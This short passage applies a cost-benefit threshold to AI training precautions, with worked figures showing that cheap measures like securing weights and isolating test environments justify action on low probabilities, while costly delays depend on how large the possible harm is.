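A precaution is worthwhile if p > c/(rL), where p is the chance that the run leads to a particular harm, c is the cost of the precaution, r is the share of the risk it removes, and L is the size of the harm. For a hypothetical harm of $10 billion and a precaution that halves the risk, spending an extra $20 million on security before training is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 0.4 percent. A delay that costs $1 billion and also halves the risk is worthwhile if the chance is above 20 percent.

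A government can therefore require cheap precautions on little more than a suspicion. Examples include securing the weights, cutting test environments off from the internet, and agreeing in advance whom to call when a test goes wrong. Only a much better forecast or a much larger possible harm would justify a long delay. If the harm is $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the $1 billion delay is worthwhile at a chance of only 0.02 percent. No forecasting method for AI can distinguish a chance that small from zero, so the dispute over delaying training depends largely on how bad, and how permanent, people think the worst outcome could be.
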